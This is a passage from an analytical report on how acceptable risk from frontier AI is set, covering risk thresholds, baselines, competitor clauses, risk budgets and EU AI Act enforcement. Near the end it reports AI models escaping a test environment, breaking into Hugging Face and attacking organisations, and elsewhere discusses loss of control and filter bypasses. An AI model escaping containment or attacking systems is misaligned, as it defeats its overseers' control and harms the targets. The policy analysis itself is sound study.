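Limits also pressure companies to produce low estimates, which is perhaps the most serious objection while companies assess themselves. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each one about a single step. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider how attackers get the idea and another how they obtain the material. No assessor could then easily adjust an answer to get the desired total. However, assessors who see only one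 step may miss a cause that affects several, so somebody independent should still examine the whole calculation.

A company may also treat a limit as permission to create any risk below it, but a regulator can prevent this by adding a duty to reduce risk further, as HSE does.

Another objection to numerical limits is that a general-purpose model has countless effects, and its developer cannot answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, such as single events that cause large-scale harm. A further objection is that people will disagree about how to value lives, future generations and scientific progress. Koessler and colleagues admit this, but developers already make these judgements whenever they release a model.

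### Have developers lowered the standard?

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced established safety thresholds with weaker claims that nobody can verify, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Engineers in other fields use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows a failure rate between 1 and 10 per cent, and the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. By contrast, an AI developer may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. xAI's target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions is measurable, but as a failure rate it would fall in the lowest level.

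Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about safety cases. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a safety target for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help *set* targets. A developer could then choose a standard its product already meets.

This criticism is strongest when someone puts an AI model into a weapon or a power station, because those uses have established standards that the model should have to meet. It is harder to apply to a chatbot with millions of possible uses, since no existing standard limits how often it may help a terrorist. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that traditional safety cases suit frontier AI, because these cases are less useful when risks are numerous and poorly defined, and can create a false sense of safety.

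### Deciding without a binding number

Qualitative limits, such as a ban on giving attackers "meaningful uplift", are easier to agree on and can cover harms that are hard to count. But Jackson and colleagues note that such phrases are too vague to enforce consistently.

Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against a release. An online post, *the basic argument for ai safety*, calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that humanity might not survive. A commenter objects that there is little evidence such technology is near. Precaution therefore still requires a judgement about when a danger is credible. It also requires a standard of proof, because no developer can prove that its model is completely safe. Precaution is most reasonable when a harm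 would be irreversible and little would be lost by waiting.

Robust decision-making, which planners use for climate change and natural disasters, does not need agreed probabilities. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in all of them. In this invented example, the figures are lives saved per year minus lives lost:

| Option | Few capable attackers | Some | Many |
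|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 199 | 100 | −4,800 |
| Release to vetted users | 150 | 145 | 50 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model to vetted users saves lives in every future. At worst, it saves 49 fewer lives than the best option for that future. Releasing it to everyone could lead to 4,850 more deaths than the best option, and not releasing it could lead to 199 more. A regulator could therefore choose vetted access without estimating how likely each future is.

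The answer still depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added one in which a vetted user stole the model and used it to kill 10,000 people, withholding the model could look best. Ziosi and colleagues say it is largely untested whether such methods suit frontier AI. The main advantage of these methods may be that they draw attention to cautious options between full release and no release.

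Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable. They suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could trigger further detailed tests, possibly by outside evaluators, which would make an inconvenient estimate harder to ignore. A regulator could require these tests even if the estimate were too uncertain to justify an automatic ban. If the regulator compared the upper end of the estimated range with the threshold, greater uncertainty would lead to more scrutiny, and developers would have a reason to collect better evidence.

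## How should a limit account for other models, other developers and later years?

A limit on risk needs a scope as well as a number. A regulator could apply it to one model, to everything one company has released or to all the AI models in use. The regulator must also decide whether to count danger that would exist without the model.

An absolute criterion limits the total risk of some harm, whatever its source. A marginal criterion limits only the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose a regulator is concerned about an attack that kills 1,000 people. It sets an absolute limit of 5 in 10,000 a year and a marginal limit of 2 in 10,000:

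| Situation | Yearly chance before release | Yearly chance after release | Absolute limit | Marginal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many capable models already exist | 9 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | Fails | Passes |
| No capable model exists | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | Passes | Fails |

The release in the first row adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, like the hypothetical release described earlier. Even if the regulator blocked it, the country's total risk would still be nearly twice the absolute limit, so the regulator would have to act on the older models too. A marginal limit alone would let the total keep rising.

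Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal limits where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated as an amount, not a percentage, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from sharks. Loss of control, however, cannot happen without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much language models add to the risk that exists without them, and notes that loss of control has no such baseline.

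### Choosing a baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe several of the baselines that AI companies and testers use:

| Baseline | Example | Does it move as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | An attacker with no access to any model | No |
| Existing tools | Amazon's comparison with published research and internet search | Only if "tools" include AI models |
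| A past date | The models available in 2023 | No |
| The company's previous model | A 2024 government test of an upgraded Claude model | Yes, with each new version |
| Competitors' models | Microsoft's comparison with available open-weight models | Yes, whenever a competitor releases a better model |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI, from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

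Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the chance of an attack by up to 10 per cent compared with the models before it. If every release raised it by the full 10 per cent, the chance would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases and 117 times as high after 50, even though every developer obeyed the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth. It also rejects comparing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, only with the developer's previous open-weight release.

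A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company holding to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals. A comparison with 2023 also can't show how much one more release would change the risk today. Developers could avoid much of the problem by reporting both the risk their model adds today and how far all models together have raised the risk since 2023.

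### The railway precedent

French railways have long used a baseline rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). Under it, a new transport system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The word "overall" allows some trade-offs. Suppose an average of three people a year die on an old metro line, two in collisions and one on the platforms. On its replacement, 0.5 would die in collisions and 1.5 on the platforms. The new line passes because total deaths fall to two, even though its platforms are more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in general risk management, under which a greater risk in one place may be acceptable if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much.

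GAMAB works well for railways because the old system usually closes when the new one opens. The next system must then be at least as safe as that safer replacement, so the standard tends to become stricter. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that take over an existing process, comparing each system with whatever it replaces. But a new frontier model does not replace its competitors' models. If a developer compares its model with the least careful competitor's, the standard can become looser over time.

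Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They draw a closer parallel with biology, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict outside oversight.

### What companies may do when a competitor is less careful

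By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen AI developers with published safety frameworks compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. The clauses differ:

- **OpenAI**, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, allows itself to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards.
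- **Google DeepMind**, in its September 2025 framework, may lower its protection against theft if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security.
- **Meta**, in its February 2025 framework, treats a risk as critical only if an attack would not occur without "this particular model".
- **Microsoft and Amazon** compare their models with tools that are already available, which can include other developers' models.

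OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

Taken literally, Meta's wording would let two companies both release models that could each supply the one piece of help an attacker lacks. The attacker could use either model, so neither is essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

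Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones.

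In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and stopped promising to reach an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of what others did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is smaller, it must publish its reasoning about competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning is a major part of the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board, must both approve the risk report.

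In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that rewriting the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new policy does commit Anthropic to more caution in some circumstances. If the company has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk.

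"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told securities regulators in November that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model met the threshold. The commitment to delay could therefore matter soon, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has a clear lead.

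### Does holding back alone achieve anything?

A safeguard may do little good if attackers can easily avoid it. Suppose 20 groups want help with an attack, and an unfiltered model already gives it to all of them. If a second developer adds a filter to an equally capable model, the filter stops none of the groups and inconveniences honest users. Anthropic fears that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

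*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can also lower the total risk by raising its competitors' standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. This account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who has a strong interest in the argument. The argument gives a company more reason to keep a good safeguard than to drop it when a competitor does.

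Before relaxing a safeguard, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguard would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed a capability threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret.

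Attackers may not switch between models as easily as the example assumes. If five of the 20 groups know only the filtered model, 15 groups would get help with the filter in place and 20 without it. Some attackers may be unable to run an open-weight model, and others could combine two models with different strengths.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whether or not a competitor's chatbot is just as bad. Similarly, if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with an independent 1 per cent chance would raise the chance of at least one escape to 1.99 per cent.

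Marginal reasoning can also hide most of a risk. A discussion prompted by the online post *Marginal risk is BS* included an example of three equally dangerous developers. Any two of them create an 86.4 per cent risk, and the third adds only 2.88 percentage points, so each can truthfully claim to add that little. These contributions total less than 9 points, although the three developers together create a risk of about 89 per cent.

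Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable.

Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies consider what competitors will probably do, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor helps a little, but developers would still measure their own caution against that of the least careful one.

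A competitor clause is easiest to defend when an equally capable model is well known, easy to use and impossible to withdraw, and when the danger is deliberate misuse. The company that would save money by invoking the clause should not be the only judge of whether these conditions hold.

### How small risks add up

If *n* models each have a yearly chance *p* of causing a disaster, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

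1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula works for one model over *n* years. For models like the hypothetical release, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it gives:

| Models | Years | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 − 0.9999²⁰ | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ | 0.5% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9.5% |

Every one of these models would pass the marginal limit of 2 in 10,000.

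Over a long enough time, any constant yearly risk makes a disaster almost certain, but if the risk falls steadily, the total can stay small forever. For example, if one model's yearly risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every ten years, its chance of ever causing a disaster would be about 0.2 per cent. A limit that tightens over time could therefore protect later generations better than a constant one, even if it started somewhat higher.

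### Sharing out a risk budget

A risk budget starts with a ceiling on the total and divides it among sources or years. Suppose a government allows all AI models together a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and ten developers each have five models in use. Each model's equal share is:

1/100,000 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1 in 5 million a year

The hypothetical release carries 500 times this risk. Each model's share depends on how many models there are, just as the share for each aviation failure condition depended on regulators' assumption that there were 100. If each developer added five models a year and retired none, there would be 550 models after ten years, and each one's share would shrink to 1 in 55 million.

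Climate policy has the best-known budget of this kind. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so high emissions now leave less for later. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last roughly 12 years.

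Radiation protection combines a cumulative limit with a yearly one. International recommendations allow a worker a dose of 100 millisieverts over five years, but no more than 50 in any one year. For polluted rivers in the United States, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant the water can safely receive, divide that amount among factories, farms and other sources, and reserve some as a margin of safety.

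In the 1960s, an international committee set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth during the period of exploration, and divided that limit among spacefaring countries. In the 1980s, it largely replaced probability calculations with cleaning requirements for different types of mission, because the probabilities were so hard to estimate.

Governments could divide an AI risk budget among developers in several ways. **Equal shares** are simple, but a company could split itself in two to get a second share, and a developer of trivial apps would be allowed as much risk as one whose models find new medicines. **Shares by benefit** would avoid both problems if somebody could measure the benefits. But companies would have an incentive to exaggerate them, and established companies could prove them more easily than newcomers.

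**Auctions and tradable permits** direct safety spending to where it reduces risk most cheaply. Suppose developer A can cut its yearly risk by 1 in a million for $2 million, while the same cut would cost developer B $20 million. If B pays A $10 million for a permit and A makes the cut instead, the total risk is the same and they save $18 million together. An auction would also raise money that a government could spend on vaccines or other defences. However, the richest developers could buy most of the permits.

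A market in permits for catastrophic AI risk would let developers save money by lowering their risk estimates as well as by making their models safer, because no instrument measures the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. American power stations have traded permits for sulphur dioxide since the 1990s, but instruments in their chimneys record how much they emit. Europe's carbon market had trouble even with measurable emissions. Governments gave out too many permits in its first phase, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero.

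**First come, first served** requires the least administration. Much of the western United States divides river water this way, and in a drought the holders of the oldest rights take their full share first. For AI, the rule would reward developers for releasing models before they had finished testing them, and could leave no room under the limit for a safer model that arrived later.

A workable scheme would probably resemble the one for rivers. A regulator would hold part of the budget in reserve and set each developer's share after checking its safeguards. Developers could trade shares later if estimates of risk became reliable enough.

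### Why AI is harder to budget for

The formula for combining risks assumes that models fail independently, but many developers use similar data and methods. If the same cleverly worded request got past the filters of all 20 models, 20 attacks might follow at once. In the extreme case where the models always fail together, the chance of a disaster in any year is only 1 in 10,000, but it would kill 20,000 people. The expected toll is two deaths a year whether the models fail independently or together. Under a budget that counted only the chance of a disaster, models that fail together would look 20 times safer. The Dutch societal risk line, however, would require a disaster that killed 20,000 people to be 400 times rarer than one that killed 1,000.

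A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A closed model that is retired after one year adds one year of risk. An open-weight model with the same yearly risk that people run for 20 years adds 20 times as much, so a regulator might have to count all of that risk against the developer's share of the limit on the day of release. The total would be hard to estimate, because better defences could make an old model harmless, while users could remove its safeguards or teach it new skills.

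Newcomers also need a share of the budget. If the regulator in the example reserved a fifth for them, the allowance for each of the 50 existing models would fall to 1 in 6.25 million. Unlike a river authority, which can refuse a new factory permission to discharge waste, a government cannot stop a developer abroad from releasing a model that people everywhere can download. After such a release, the government would have to tighten everyone else's limits or admit that the total risk had exceeded the ceiling.

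Nobody currently tracks the total risk from all developers' models. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks tend to judge dangers separately and often don't explain how to combine them. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is relatively small, but nobody can work out the total from one company's reports. Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which would require somebody to add it up. A regulator could start with a register of the models in use, each developer's estimate of the risk its models add to a fixed baseline, and the safeguards the models are thought to share.

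## What does European law require before a developer may accept a risk?

The European Commission's AI Office already collects some of the information that such a register would need. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. The underlying duties come from the AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

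The Act has two sets of rules on risk. One covers AI systems it calls "high-risk" because they have sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on one of these models, the high-risk rules cover the system and the other rules cover the model.

### "Judged to be acceptable"

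For high-risk systems, Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and inform, and sometimes train, the organisations that use the system.

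The article does not specify who makes the judgement, but in practice the provider makes it first because it runs the risk management process. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, the provider also certifies its own system, although a national authority may later disagree. An outside body checks some products, such as many medical devices.

The standard for judging risk acceptable is also disputed. The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, which some legal scholars called unworkable. They wanted providers to be allowed to consider reasonableness and the cost of safeguards, with guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. The final text covers only "relevant" residual risk but omits Parliament's word "reasonably".

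Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls occasionally delays an ambulance that a patient urgently needs. A second program could halve these mistakes at a cost of €20 million a year. On one reading of Article 9, the provider would have to add the second program, because doing so is technically feasible and the article does not mention cost. On another reading, the provider could leave it out, because a different paragraph of the article limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. The provider might also argue that the present risk is acceptable because human dispatchers make more mistakes.

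Technical standards were supposed to make the duty clearer. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Even a finished standard on risk may not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the international standard for medical devices, for example, manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

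The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists these delays among the problems that made compliance harder than expected. The amended Act postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 9(5) therefore does not bind anyone yet, and courts are unlikely to interpret it for several years.

### What counts as a systemic risk

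The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
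- It can spread widely through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

Unlike California's law, the European definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It can therefore cover a gradual loss of democratic control, but developers have less idea how large a harm must be to count. Read literally, the definition also changes as AI improves. An ability could stop being "high-impact" once the leading models move well beyond it, even if it is still as dangerous.

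Article 55 gives these providers four duties, according to a guide to the rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk, or use the word "acceptable".

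### How the Code turns this into a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills that gap for companies that sign it. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) writing the chapter on safety and security. Two of the drafters, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote research on risk thresholds described in earlier sections.

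A company first lists the systemic risks from its model. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as risks to the environment or economic security. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give these estimates as ranges, in percentages and euros of damage, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

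The company then sets its acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company may add estimates of risk or measures of how the model tends to behave. For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain why its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable both individually and together.

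The company must also leave a safety margin when it applies the criteria. Suppose it sets a biology tier at 60 per cent on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and its new model scores 50 per cent. If users have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 15 points after release, for example by finding better ways to prompt them, the company should allow for a score of 65 per cent and treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for tests that miss an ability and for attackers who get around safeguards.

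A company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must make them acceptable before going ahead, which can mean keeping the model off the market, restricting access or recalling it. The company must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment from the beginning.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail. The report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that relies on a misuse filter, for example, might say that its justification would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filter. In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

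### Models similar to ones already judged safe

A company can avoid some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the full assessment. The company must also know it in detail, so it is usually one of the company's own models. There must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

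The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. It must not create any materially different route to harm, and the company must not know of any other change that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

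This comparison is stricter than many in companies' own policies, because a less careful competitor's model will rarely qualify as the reference. But models released before the Code qualify without having passed its assessment. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. These increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. It is unclear whether a model can serve as a reference if its developer skipped part of the assessment.

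The Code is more lenient about protecting models from theft. A company does not have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable if thieves would gain nothing from the weaker model, but it means one developer's open release can lower the protection required of others.

### Who sets the level

The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it sets no numerical limit on the chance of a catastrophe. It defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria companies use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. It does set numbers for other requirements. Companies must protect their models against attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and they must report a death involving their model within ten days.

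Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the hypothetical release, which has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. One might accept that chance, while the other might accept no more than 1 in a million. Both could be following the Code if they justified their criteria and the AI Office did not object.

The best argument for this approach is that regulators do not yet know enough to choose a good numerical limit. American nuclear regulators spent years testing their safety goals and still refused to make them licensing standards. The EU has been slow to agree on standards even for narrower AI systems, so a limit for frontier models could be out of date before it took effect. Under the Code, companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and keep up with the state of the art. They must also set measurable tiers in advance, which AI Frontiers'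 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) considers progress because it makes the tiers harder to change when a valuable model is ready for release.

The main objection is that a company can choose a limit its product already meets. A measurable tier does not prevent this, because a company can measure a model's abilities precisely and still accept a very high risk. The public may also find the choice hard to judge, because although the AI Office sees the full framework, the company only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

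The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards shared risk tiers. They favoured quantitative tiers, which make clear how much harm to expect from a given ability, and systematic qualitative analysis where quantification doesn't work. Shared tiers would give each company much less freedom to choose a limit that suits it. The AI Office could start by comparing the frameworks it receives and asking the companies with the most permissive limits to justify them.

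### The companies that signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says they have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

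OpenAI's published criteria are one example of what a signatory can use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with the Code's rule on acceptance criteria. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons has the structure the Code calls for, a capability tier followed by a judgement about safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much risk may remain.

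OpenAI's newer compliance document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, but the Code's wording requires at least one measurable tier for it because it is one of the four compulsory risks.

Anthropic no longer promises to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do, yet as a signatory it may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Its policy is compatible with this obligation if the quoted phrase covers only the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already create, but the two may conflict if the phrase covers all the harm that people could do with the model.

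### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million.

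A company that expected to earn more than that from an early release might accept the fine, so the Commission's other powers matter too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it will use them. The Commission's evaluators can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including to the weights, and can require the company to stop recording what they do. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. Since the Act sets no maximum risk, the Commission would probably have to argue that the company had failed to assess or mitigate the danger properly.

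In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. During the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

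Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports the Commission's side, because both companies signed it and it covers development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so breaking a promise in it does not by itself prove that a company broke the law.

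## Who may decide how much risk everyone bears?

European law leaves the first judgement about acceptable risk to the developer, subject to the AI Office's objections. Many experts want developers to have less say than that. In autumn 2024, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 379 experts for their views on thresholds for advanced AI, and 166 took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answers on who should set thresholds were:

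| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Money probably explains much of the distrust of companies. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds scored 1.54, the second-highest of the survey's 98 statements. The experts were less sure about numerical thresholds. Support for them averaged 0.62, which Schuett and colleagues call moderate agreement, but 32 per cent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, more than for any other statement. Opinion on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release averaged exactly zero.

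The survey had no questions about who would choose a panel's members or what would happen if they disagreed. About 61 per cent of the respondents who gave their country lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the results are weak evidence of what people want in countries without an AI industry.

### What each candidate has to offer

Developers know their own models best and can act fastest. But they profit from going ahead, and the people a catastrophe would kill did not choose them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that this concern is genuine, but points out that it did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. Makers of food and medicines also know their products best, but *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and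 colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers in those industries are not the sole judges of safety.

Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Karpf doubts this will make them independent. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn may also soon apply to join them. Amodei has since proposed a law on embedded evaluators, which would address the lack of a legal requirement but not the pay gap. A regulator could employ the evaluators and charge the companies for them, as the main supervisor of American national banks does with its examiners.

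Regulators can hire specialists, compare companies and demand evidence, and they have no product to sell. But they depend on developers for much of their information, and their staff may hope to work for those developers later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still proposes a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block a model if independent tests showed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsened the other three. The proposal includes protection against political favouritism, but it does not specify how much risk is unacceptable. Someone with more authority than an unelected agency needs to set that limit.

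Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable within their own countries, because voters can remove their members. They can also weigh an AI risk against jobs, medicine and national security. But they work slowly, and Amodei warns that in the several years Congress may take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something that outperforms people at most mental work. Legislators are also open to lobbying, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote its own legislative proposals. A legislature could save time by setting the risk limit itself and letting a regulator update the tests.

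The public has the strongest claim to decide because it bears the risk. Some experts in the OECD survey objected that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an attack is, but experts have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept in return for better medicines. A more serious difficulty is that members of the public have conflicting interests, as the seriously ill and the healthy young do, and a majority in one country cannot consent for people in another.

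### Who decides in late 2026

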